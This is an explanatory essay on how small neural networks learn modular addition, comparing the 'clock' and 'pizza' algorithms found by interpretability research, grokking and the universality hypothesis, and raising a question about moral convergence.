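# Different internal algorithms in neural networks that learn the same arithmetic, and what they imply for moral convergence

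## What it means to compute the same thing in a different way

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. One of the simplest tasks it can be given is addition on a circle, as when eight o'clock plus six hours makes two o'clock. Two networks can learn to give the same answer to every sum, yet researchers who have examined how they work report different procedures inside. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described two such procedures, and hints of more complicated ones, in networks that had all learned from the same set of sums. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the reported procedures are versions of a single one. The dispute is over what it takes for two systems to reach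 an answer in the same way.

### Three ways to add six hours to eight o'clock

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number p, called the modulus. The result of a + b modulo p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. On a clock, p is 12, so 8 + 6 gives 2, because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. The numbers run from 0 to p − 1, so the 12 on a clock counts as 0.

Someone adding 8 and 6 on a clock numbered 0 to 11 could find the answer, 2, in a table of all 144 sums without doing any arithmetic. They could also add in the usual way, get 14, and subtract 12 because 14 is past 11. Or they could turn a dial on which each hour takes up 30°. The pointer starts at 240° for the 8 and moves another 180° for the 6. It ends at 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, so it points to the 2. The dial needs no subtraction because a full turn brings the pointer back to where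 it was.

The three methods give the same answer for all 144 pairs, but they need different amounts of resources (the table grows with the square of the modulus) and fail in different ways. A smudged entry in the table affects only one sum. A person who forgets to subtract gets the 66 sums above 11 wrong. If the pointer slips by 20°, every answer moves up by one.

### Function, algorithm and machinery

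The usual vocabulary for this comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who explained it in *Vision* (1982) using a supermarket cash register. The most abstract of his three levels describes what the register computes and why. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order in which goods reach the cashier should not change the bill. Paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and buying an item and then returning it should cost nothing. Marr pointed out that these conditions define addition without specifying a numeral system or a machine. They specify a function, the pairing of inputs with outputs.

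The second level is the algorithm, meaning the sequence of steps from input to output, and the way the numbers are represented. Most cash registers use decimal digits and carry from right to left. The third level is the physical device. A child who adds and carries on paper may be using the same algorithm as a register made of wires and transistors. Marr's other example was a machine built from wooden construction toys that plays noughts and crosses by a standard unbeatable method.

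David Marr stressed that the way numbers are represented limits which algorithms are practical. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Decimal makes it easy to spot a power of ten and hard to spot a power of two, binary does the reverse, and Roman numerals make multiplication hard. But several algorithms can work on the same representation. For example, Zhong and colleagues claim that the two main procedures in their networks both start by placing the numbers on a circle, then compute the answer differently.

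The algorithm is easy to tell apart from the machinery in a child or a cash register, but much harder to tell apart in a neural network. McCracken and colleagues draw a comparison with breadth-first search, a textbook method for exploring a web of links by visiting all of a point's neighbours, then all of theirs. One programmer may store the waiting points in a linked list and another in a queue, and the resulting machine code can look quite different, but both have written breadth-first search. In their view, the differences between the networks are also differences of implementation. Marr's scheme cannot settle the question by itself, because coarse and fine descriptions of an algorithm both belong to his second level. He did offer a practical test, which is to push algorithms to their limits, where different ones tend to fail in very different ways. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio had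 applied this test to their own first algorithm for depth vision. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain used a different algorithm, but they kept their account of what the brain was computing.

### Inside a small network

The networks studied are mostly small transformers, the design behind today's large language models, often with a single layer. The sum 8 + 6 enters such a network as symbols that carry no information about size or order. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of experiment in *Grokking*. They stress that a network has to learn everything about the symbols from the equations in which they occur. They point out that adding modulo 96 and multiplying the nonzero numbers modulo 97 are therefore the same task for the network, because the two tables are identical once the symbols are renamed.

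The network first replaces each symbol with an embedding, a list of numbers it has learned for that symbol. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses lists of 128 numbers. One can picture each list as the coordinates of a point and ask how the points for 0, 1, 2 and so on are arranged.

Attention then blends the lists that belong to the different symbols. In a standard transformer, the proportions of the blend depend on the symbols, so the network can multiply two quantities that both vary with the input. Zhong and colleagues also built networks with fixed proportions, where attention amounts to adding the two lists. This difference matters because only some ways of adding on a circle need a multiplication.

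The blended list then goes to a bank of units, 512 of them in the network of Nanda and colleagues. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it and applies a rule called ReLU (for rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero. The network needs a rule like this because weighted sums alone cannot do modular addition. In addition modulo 2, for example, the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) should give 0, while (0, 1) and (1, 0) should give 1. If every input added its own fixed amount to the score for each answer, each answer's total score over the first two pairs would equal its total over the last two, so no choice of amounts could get all four right. Just two ReLU units, one given x and the other −x, add up to the absolute value of x, which weighted sums alone cannot produce.

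Finally, the network produces a score, or logit, for each candidate answer and chooses the answer with the highest logit. The margin is the gap between the logit of the right answer and the highest logit of a wrong one. If the right answer is 2, with a logit of 9, and the highest logit of a wrong answer is 4, the margin is 5. Another network might also choose 2 but with a much smaller margin, and the two would look identical to anyone who compared only their answers. The pattern of logits across the whole table gave Zhong and colleagues one of their first signs that two networks worked differently.

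### Learning the table

A network's weights, its adjustable numbers, start out random, and training changes them in many small steps, each meant to improve the network's scores on a set of training examples. Nanda and colleagues worked with a modulus of 113, which makes 12,769 possible pairs. They trained on 30 per cent of these and held out the rest to test whether the network could answer sums that were not in its training examples. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) gives the finite table as a reason for using modular arithmetic in such work, since researchers can check every held-out sum. They can therefore establish that two networks compute the same function by checking every pair, which is possible for few other tasks given to neural networks.

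Many of these experiments add weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero, so a weight stays away from zero only if it helps the network fit the training examples. In one set of comparisons, Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data a network needed, compared with most other adjustments they tried.

In their best-known experiment, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Within a thousand steps it answered almost all its training examples correctly, but its accuracy on the held-out half was still around chance. That accuracy changed little until about 100,000 steps, then climbed close to perfect after nearly a million. They gave the name grokking to this late jump from memorising training examples to answering unseen ones correctly. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the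 team discovered it by accident when a member went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run.

In terms of the clock, a network that has only memorised is a lookup table with most of its entries blank, so it has no basis for answering sums it hasn't seen. A network that answers those sums correctly must have learned some of the structure of addition, and it then makes sense to ask which procedure it uses. Nanda and colleagues found that the general procedure develops gradually while held-out accuracy is still poor, and that accuracy jumps when weight decay removes the memorised answers. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) take this as evidence against the idea that language models are giant lookup tables. It does show that a transformer can move beyond memorisation, but a single-layer network trained on one task is weak evidence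 about what any particular large model has done.

Researchers still disagree about how much grokking depends on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or a similar restraint on the weights, and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) ranks weight decay as the dominant influence, with moderate strengths working best. But Power and colleagues did their million-step run without it, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) argues that the delay in generalization can persist without it.

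### Taking a network apart

Reverse-engineering a network means using its weights and the numbers that pass through it to work out which algorithm it runs. Researchers call this mechanistic interpretability, and Millière and Buckner place it on Marr's second level. The weights are a complete description of the network, but they don't explain how it works. The researcher looks for regularities, proposes that a certain part of the network carries out a certain step, and writes down what that part should compute if the proposal is right. A part identified in this way is called a circuit.

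A network may not use a pattern that researchers find in its numbers. Millière and Buckner imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but no one would conclude that the pond represents the word. To test whether the network uses the pattern, researchers delete a component (ablation) or overwrite its numbers with others, then check whether the output changes as their account predicts. When Nanda and colleagues removed the components that their account treated as essential, the network's accuracy fell to chance. When they removed nearly everything else, its performance improved slightly.

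Working out a network's algorithm is slow, and the value of doing so depends on whether the finding carries over to other networks. The universality hypothesis is the claim that networks trained on similar tasks form similar internal circuits. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two versions. Strong universality says that the same circuits arise in all networks with similar training. Weak universality says that the networks share common principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. They trained networks on modular addition and related operations, such as combining rearrangements of five objects, and reported that all of them used one general algorithm. Which of the algorithm's possible components a network used, and how many, varied with its random starting point. They concluded that only the weak version held. The general algorithm is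 also disputed. McCracken and colleagues cite later work by Stander and others, who examined networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and described the circuits differently.

Whether universality holds affects how researchers study new models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) suggests that if universality were true in its strongest sense, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features that recur across models. If it is false, they would have to start largely from scratch with each new model, and Chughtai and colleagues recommend turning instead to automated tools that work directly on large models. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) gathers findings that networks of different sizes and designs, and from different random starts, often arrive at similar representations. These findings are encouraging for universality,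 but they don't show that the networks share an algorithm, for the reason Marr gave about numerals. Modular addition became a counterexample because Zhong and colleagues seemed to have found different circuits for that one small task. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) to have removed the counterexample, which they say makes the hypothesis possible again.

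### From sums to morals

A similar question arises about the convergence argument, which is common in moral philosophy. According to this argument, people working independently reach the same mathematical results because those results are true and capable minds can find them. If there are also moral truths, sufficiently capable minds, whether human, alien or artificial, should come to agree on those too. But two systems that agree about sums may share only their answers, or also the steps they use to reach them. Would moral convergence mean reaching the same moral conclusions, or also reaching them by the same steps?

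## Adding numbers by rotating round a circle

The first procedure for modular addition that researchers described in detail inside a network resembles a clock face, on which each hour takes up 30°. It represents the numbers as angles and adds the angles, which a transformer does with multiplications and weighted sums. Nanda and colleagues called it the Fourier multiplication algorithm, but it is now usually called the clock algorithm, a name Zhong and colleagues gave it later.

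### From angles to scores

If the numbers 0 to p − 1 are spaced evenly round a circle, the number a lies at an angle of 2πa/p, where 2π is a full turn, and its coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle. The numbers can also go round the circle k times, where k is called the frequency. Each step then covers k/p of a turn, so a lies at 2πka/p. In the clock algorithm, the embedding of each input, a or b, contains the cosine and sine of its angle at a handful of frequencies.

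The network then needs the coordinates of a + b. Write x for the angle of a and y for the angle of b at one frequency. The angle-addition identities of school trigonometry give:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Every term on the right multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Weighted sums can't do this but attention can, so Zhong and colleagues regard attention as crucial to the algorithm.

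The last step scores each candidate answer c. If z is the angle of c at the same frequency, its score is:

cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

The coordinates of c don't depend on a or b, so the network can store them in its weights and needs only a weighted sum to compute each score. To get the logit for c, the network adds these scores over its frequencies k, giving the sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). When c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or p, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1, the maximum.

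For p = 7, the sum 3 + 6 is 9, which equals 2 modulo 7. At frequency 1, adding 1 rotates a point by about 51.4°. The 3 is therefore at 154.3°, with coordinates (−0.90, 0.43), and the 6 is at 308.6°, with coordinates (0.62, −0.78). The angle-addition identities give a cosine of (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22 and a sine of (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97. These are the coordinates of the 2, at 102.9°, so the calculation reaches the answer without computing 9 or subtracting 7.

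The scores for all seven candidates, at frequencies 1, 2 and 3, are:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

### Why one circle is not enough

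In exact arithmetic, frequency 1 would be enough, because the right answer, 2, scores 1, while its neighbours, 1 and 3, score only 0.62. But the margin shrinks as p grows. With p = 113, the neighbours of the right answer score 0.998, and a network would have to multiply all its scores by about 6,500 to get a margin of 10. Using a different single frequency doesn't help. Since 113 is prime, every frequency puts the numbers on the same 113 points, just in a different order.

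That difference in order makes several frequencies useful together. At frequency 2, the order round the circle of seven is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so the neighbours of 2 are 5 and 6. At frequency 3, the order is 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2, and the neighbours of 2 are 4 and 0. A wrong answer next to the right one on one circle is far from it on another, so its scores largely cancel. With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every other answer scores −0.5, so the margin rises from 0.38 to 3.5.

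Seven has only these three distinct frequencies, because frequencies 4, 5 and 6 repeat them in mirror image. Doubling each total in the table, adding 1 and dividing by 7 gives exactly 1 for the right answer and 0 for all the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the general version of this result. Waves at all the frequencies together reproduce the whole addition table, so a network can use the same few waves for every entry, whereas a lookup table stores each entry separately. The text adds that a network need not carry out the formula literally.

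Networks use far fewer frequencies than they could. A modulus of 113 has 56 distinct frequencies, and the main network of Nanda and colleagues used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Frequency 14 alone barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the number eight places away, which scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn make almost exactly one full turn. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total and the right answer scores 5.

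McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a reasonable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For p = 113, their bound implies that four frequencies picked at random have at least a 50% chance of giving a margin above a tenth of the top score. They also found that networks can learn a solution with a single frequency, but rarely do.

### The evidence from one network

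Nanda and colleagues worked this out from a single-layer transformer trained on 30 per cent of the pairs modulo 113. It had four parallel attention heads, each blending the embeddings in its own proportions. The network received a, b and an equals sign, and the researchers read its answer at the equals sign. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training examples, and accuracy on the unseen pairs neared 100 per cent after about 10,000.

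They first looked for waves in the embedding using a Fourier transform, which splits any list of values for the numbers 0 to 112 into waves of different frequencies, much as a chord can be split into notes. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable strength, whereas all 56 would have had similar strength if the network had stored the numbers haphazardly. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of those six. The attention proportions, the activity of the ReLU units and the logits also rose and fell in regular waves as a and b changed.

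A pattern like this is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the network can use the waves. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained several designs of language model on the same text and found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in how all of them represented numbers. The wave with period 10 was stronger in an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, than in a transformer. Yet a simple classifier trained to predict a number's last digit from the LSTM's embeddings did no better than chance. Even a plain count of how often each number occurs in the text has the same peaks. Fu and colleagues therefore call inferring modular structure from a spectrum unreliable, and they cite Nanda and colleagues as an example of work that does this. That criticism would be serious if the spectra were the only evidence.

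The weights between the ReLU units and the logits provide further evidence. Through these weights, the logits depend almost entirely on ten combinations of the units' activity, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. If the network uses the clock algorithm, the combination for the cosine at frequency 14 should be a multiple of cos x cos y − sin x sin y, so the two products should have equal and opposite coefficients. The measured coefficients were 44.6 and −43.6. The predicted form accounted for between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation across the ten combinations. A sum of five cosine terms accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the more than 1.4 million logits over all pairs and candidates.

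Nanda and colleagues then found that the activity of 433 of the 512 individual units closely followed a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency and their products. Each of these units also affected the logits only through waves of its own frequency, so the network seems to run five small calculations side by side and add up the results.

Finally, they altered the network and measured the effect by its loss, the penalty that training reduces. The loss is close to zero if the network gives nearly all the probability to the right answer, and about 4.7 if it spreads the probability evenly over all 113 answers. The intact network had a loss of 0.00000024 on unseen pairs. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, and removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. When the researchers deleted the ten combinations from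 the units' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

Other networks gave similar results. Four more networks with different random starts learned three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones, and all four did worse than guessing when those frequencies were removed. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained 100 networks on addition and related tasks with the same modulus and the same share of pairs. In every one, deleting the selected waves cut accuracy by at least 96 percentage points.

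### The step in the middle

The evidence is most direct for the algorithm's first and last steps. The waves are visible in the embedding weights, and the deletions show that the network depends on the waves for a + b when it scores the candidates. The middle step, in which the network combines the separate waves for a and b into waves for their sum, is less certain because the evidence for it is largely fitted formulas.

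The fitted formulas contain the products in the angle-addition identities, but this does not show that the network carried out those identities term by term. If a ReLU unit receives a plain sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, its output also contains products of the two, because the unit cuts off the negative part of the sum. Replacing the 433 units with their formulas left accuracy unchanged, which confirms that the formulas describe the units' output well but doesn't explain how the units compute it.

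Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four attention heads multiplied waves, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. In their analysis, the other two heads only strengthened waves already in the embedding. The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must then come mainly from the ReLU units. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that the original analysis described what enters and leaves these units but not how they turn one into the other. This is partly self-criticism, since Lawrence Chan is an author of both papers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and argue that the clock's middle step does not occur naturally in trained networks.

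### Three phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could go back through its training and check when it began to use them. In one measurement, they kept only the five key frequencies in the logits and checked the network's performance, which shows how far the general procedure has developed. In the other, they removed those five frequencies and checked performance on the training examples. This should hardly affect a network that has memorised its examples, since memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies.

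For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised its training examples, and removing the five frequencies made little difference. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 its ordinary scores on both seen and unseen sums barely changed, so training seemed to have stalled. But removing the five frequencies did more and more damage, even on the training examples, which means the network was gradually replacing memorised answers with calculated ones. The researchers call this phase circuit formation. In the cleanup phase, from epoch 9,400 to about 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers, and the loss on unseen sums suddenly fell. The four other networks went through the same phases and also finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but their later phases came at different times.

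*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, still treats grokking as the most complete demonstration of this kind of measurement. The main limitation it notes is that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages. Someone watching the main network at epoch 5,000 would not have known to look at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would come.

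The parts of the circuit may also form at different times. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), studies of modular addition regularly find a circle in both the embeddings and the output weights, and the one in the output weights usually becomes visible first.

### Multiplication on the same circle

A method for adding angles can also be used to multiply, much as people once multiplied with tables of logarithms. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from exponent 0 to exponent 5 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. These are all the numbers except 0, and the sequence then repeats because 3 to the power of 6 is 1. The exponent that produces a number is called its discrete logarithm. To multiply 4 by 5, we add their logarithms, which are also 4 and 5, modulo 6 to get 3. The number with logarithm 3 is 6, which is the correct answer because 4 × 5 is 20, and 20 leaves 6 when divided by 7. So if the numbers are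 spaced evenly around a circle in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, they can be multiplied by adding their angles.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, reports that a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 adds the numbers' discrete logarithms by rotating round a circle. The set-up was the same as Nanda and colleagues' except for the task. Earlier researchers had found waves of every frequency in such networks, with no small set standing out, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. Nguyen found the same with the numbers in their usual order, and none of the 512 units responded mainly to a single frequency. With the numbers reordered by discrete logarithm, 496 of the units did, and four frequencies stood out in the embedding. One of the four was 56, half the number of possible logarithms (112). At that frequency, the logarithms fall on just two opposite points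 of the circle, one for even logarithms and one for odd.

One would expect this result from Power and colleagues' point about renaming the symbols. The usual order of the numbers matters only to the researcher, who can mistake a regular procedure for noise by putting the numbers in the wrong order. Two networks that look quite different could be running the same algorithm under different labels.

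Nguyen's evidence is weaker than the evidence for addition because it consists of spectra and fits, with no reported deletions to test whether the network depends on the four frequencies. The pattern appeared for ten prime moduli between 59 and 113, but at 113 only about 80 per cent of random starts produced it.

### Circles in other kinds of model

All these networks receive numbers as symbols and choose an answer from a list. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) tested a diffusion model, which has to draw its answer by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Handwritten letters from A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. Given pictures of a W (22) and a C (2), the model should draw a B (1), because 24 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23.

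The model also showed grokking when each letter had one fixed picture. The attention layer contained waves at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. The next layer mostly contained products of the two numbers' waves instead of the separate waves, combined as the angle-addition identities require. The identities accounted for 87 to 96 per cent of the variation in the combinations that the researchers tested. They took these measurements before the layer's nonlinear units acted, so the multiplication probably happened in attention. This is more direct evidence for the clock's middle step than Nanda and colleagues had for most of their frequencies, though it also comes from fits.

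Kim and colleagues then gave the model 256 different pictures of each letter. The original design no longer learned to generalise, but they added a layer before attention to sort the pictures by letter, and accuracy on unseen pairs reached 94 per cent. To find out when the model did the arithmetic, they swapped in a noisy picture of a wrong letter partway through its 50 steps. Early on, the model could replace this with the right letter. From step 20 onwards, it only ever cleaned up the wrong one. The circle inside the model gradually broke up over the same period, which suggests that the model works out the answer first and uses the remaining steps to refine the picture.

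Circles also appear in large language models that nobody trained specifically on modular addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes circular patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in Llama, a family of models made by Meta. The researchers could change the model's answers to questions about things that come in cycles by changing these patterns. But Llama appears to work out an ordinary sum first and then wrap it round, whereas the clock algorithm does both at once. Finding a circle inside a model is therefore not enough to identify its algorithm.

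Two systems that share an algorithm may also put the same number in different places. Riemenschneider and Frank trained networks to do arithmetic in two invented languages, each with its own symbols for the same 113 numbers. When the only task was addition, both languages represented answers in nearly the same part of the network, but the positions of the two symbols for a given number were almost unrelated. Addition doesn't require them to match, because there are 12,656 ways to relabel the inputs and answers while keeping every sum correct. When the networks also had to pick the larger of two numbers, which depends on the usual order, only one labelling remained possible, and the two languages largely lined up.

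## Adding numbers by averaging two points

The clock algorithm uses attention to multiply. Constant attention cannot do this because its proportions are fixed. Zhong and colleagues found that networks with constant attention still learned modular addition perfectly, and concluded that these networks used a different procedure, which they named the pizza algorithm. It averages the two points on the circle and works out the answer from the direction of the midpoint.

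On a clock face, the 8 is at 240° and the 6 is at 180°. The midpoint of the straight line between them lies inside the circle, in the direction of the 7, at 210°. Doubling 210° gives 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of the 2. The method also works for 11 + 3. Their midpoint lies in the direction of the 1, at 30°, and twice 30° is again 60°. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 2 lies on the line between the 1 and the 7.

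Each answer has its own line through the centre of the circle. The points closer to that line than to any other fill two opposite slices, like slices of a pizza. A network can therefore find the answer by identifying which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

### From the midpoint to the logits

As before, write x for the angle of a and y for the angle of b at frequency k. The coordinates of the midpoint are the averages of the two cosines and the two sines, which trigonometry turns into products:

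(cos x + cos y)/2 = cos((x − y)/2) · cos((x + y)/2)

(sin x + sin y)/2 = cos((x − y)/2) · sin((x + y)/2)

The midpoint therefore lies in the direction (x + y)/2, or exactly opposite if the shared factor cos((x − y)/2) is negative. Its distance from the centre is the absolute value of that factor. To get from this direction to x + y, the network has to double the angle. If t stands for (x + y)/2, it can do so approximately with absolute values:

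|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides agree at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than 0.17. The absolute values remove the ambiguity about direction, because opposite points have coordinates that differ only in sign. So if a network takes the absolute values of the midpoint's two coordinates and subtracts the second from the first, it gets roughly cos(x + y), multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The same subtraction with the axes turned by 45° gives roughly sin(x + y), multiplied by the same distance. Two ReLU units can compute one absolute value, so eight units are enough for the four absolute values needed at one frequency.

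The last step is the same as in the clock algorithm. The network combines these two values with the stored coordinates of each candidate c, which gives c the score:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor shrinks every candidate's score as a and b get farther apart on the circle. The second factor is the clock's score.

In the earlier example of 3 + 6 modulo 7, the points at frequency 1 are at 154.3° and 308.6°. Their midpoint is (−0.14, −0.17), only 0.22 from the centre. The absolute values give about −0.04 for the cosine and 0.20 for the sine, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 100°. This is close to the 2, at 102.9°, and well away from its neighbours, the 1 and the 3, which are each about 51° from it.

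At frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the extra factors are 0.22, 0.90 and 0.62. Multiplying the clock's scores by them gives:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | −0.81 | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| 1 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −0.56 | −0.62 |
| **2** | **0.22** | **0.90** | **0.62** | **1.75** |
| 3 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −0.56 | −0.62 |
| 4 | −0.05 | −0.81 | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.22 |
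| 6 | −0.20 | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.22 |

The right answer scores 1.75 and the best wrong answers score 0.22. The margin, calculated from the unrounded scores, is 1.52, compared with 3.5 for the clock. The sum 1 + 1 has the same answer, but its two points coincide, so every factor is 1 and the margin is the full 3.5. Any two different numbers modulo 7 give the same three factors in some order, so the margin is 1.52 for every sum except the seven that add a number to itself.

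The extra factor comes from adding the embeddings, not from the approximation with absolute values. Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y that is symmetric in x and y equals cos((x − y)/2) multiplied by something that depends only on x + y. A network that adds the embeddings first will therefore have this factor in its numbers, whatever it does next. They therefore identify the pizza algorithm by the pattern in the logits, and allow the circuit behind it to vary.

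### How trained networks double the angle

The circuits they found were more complicated than the eight-unit version. They analysed a network that had no attention and two layers of ReLU units, and it used 44 first-layer units for one of its circles. When the researchers fed in points from all round that circle, the combined output of those units closely followed 8 cos(2t + 2), which is the cosine of the doubled angle with a fixed rotation and a change of scale. The second layer's ReLU was unnecessary, since removing it left accuracy at 100 per cent and slightly reduced the loss.

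Yip and colleagues explained why so many units can do this job together. In the constant-attention networks they studied, each unit responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction and raises the logits of answers at twice that angle. The units' preferred directions are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so the sum of their effects approximates an integral whose exact value is proportional to cos(x + y − z), where z is the angle of the candidate answer. In their main network, this approximation was off by 3 to 5 per cent.

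They then trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every unit had the same main frequency in its input as in its effect on the logits. Of those, 78 clearly showed angle doubling at all their main frequencies. The account therefore fits many networks of this design, but not all.

### Two networks side by side

Zhong and colleagues argued for two different algorithms by comparing two single-layer transformers. Model A, the pizza network, had constant attention, and Model B, the clock network, had ordinary attention. (One sentence in their paper swaps the labels.) They trained both on 80 per cent of the 3,481 pairs of numbers modulo 59.

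One of their measures, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. In a network that begins by adding the embeddings, the same change to either one has the same effect. In a clock network the effects generally differ, because the effect of changing a depends on the value of b. The researchers found the direction of change in each embedding that affected the logit most, compared the two directions, and averaged the result over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. A score of 100 per cent means the directions always match. Model A scored 99.37 per cent and Model B scored 33.36 per cent.

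This is good evidence that Model A does not run the clock algorithm, but only weak evidence that it runs the pizza algorithm. Constant attention adds the embeddings whatever the network has learned, so we would expect near-perfect symmetry from the design alone.

The logits are more informative. When c is the right answer, the clock's part of the pizza formula equals 1, so in a pizza network the right answer's logit should depend only on the difference between a and b. To test this, Zhong and colleagues grouped the pairs by their difference, measured how much the right answer's logit varied within each group, and divided the average by the variation across all pairs. This ratio, which they call distance irrelevance, is near 0 if the logit depends almost entirely on the difference and near 1 if it hardly depends on it. It was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B. A perfect clock network would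 give the right answer the same logit for every pair, so Model B's figure reflects its departures from a perfect clock.

They also reduced Model A's embeddings to a single circle at a time and compared all 205,379 of its logits with both formulas. The pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation on each of three circles, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. The two formulas are so closely related that if a network's logits followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula would account for about 80 per cent of their variation. The 75 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that Model A partly used the clock algorithm.

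### Points on opposite sides

The midpoint doesn't identify the sum when the two points are exactly opposite each other. On a clock face, 10 is opposite 4 and 11 is opposite 5, so both midpoints are at the centre, even though 10 + 4 makes 2 and 11 + 5 makes 4. An odd modulus has no exactly opposite points, but some pairs come close. At frequency 1 modulo 59, two numbers 29 apart have a midpoint only 0.027 from the centre, so the right answer scores 0.027 instead of 1.

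Adding more circles helps because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. Modulo 7, for example, 3 and 6 are 154° apart at frequency 1 but only 51° apart at frequency 2, which raises the factor from 0.22 to 0.90. A clock network uses several frequencies to widen its margins, and a pizza network also needs them because each circle handles some pairs badly.

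Zhong and colleagues saw this when they reduced the embeddings to one or three circles. With one circle, Model A got 32.8 per cent of all sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at certain differences between a and b. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right. Model B got every sum right with three circles, and even with one its accuracy did not depend on the difference.

Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, trained much smaller networks with constant attention. Each number modulo 17 had an embedding of just two coordinates, which left room for only one circle. In some networks the embeddings formed a circle. The sums of pairs then fell along lines through the origin, and the regions the network assigned to different answers were shaped like slices, as the pizza algorithm requires. But these networks averaged only 60 to 77 per cent accuracy on unseen sums, depending on the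 strength of weight decay. In most of the others, the embeddings formed more or less regular grids, and accuracy was lower on average.

In Model A, each of the three main circles also had a companion at twice its frequency. If two points are opposite at one frequency, doubling the frequency brings them together. The midpoint on the companion circle points in the direction of the doubled angle, so the network can use it without taking absolute values. Zhong and colleagues found that the companion adds −cos(x − y) · cos(x + y − z) to the score of each candidate, where x, y and z are angles on the main circle. When the points are nearly opposite, −cos(x − y) is close to 1 and the companion raises the right answer's score. When they are close together, it is close to −1 and the companion lowers that score, but the main circle's score is then strongest.

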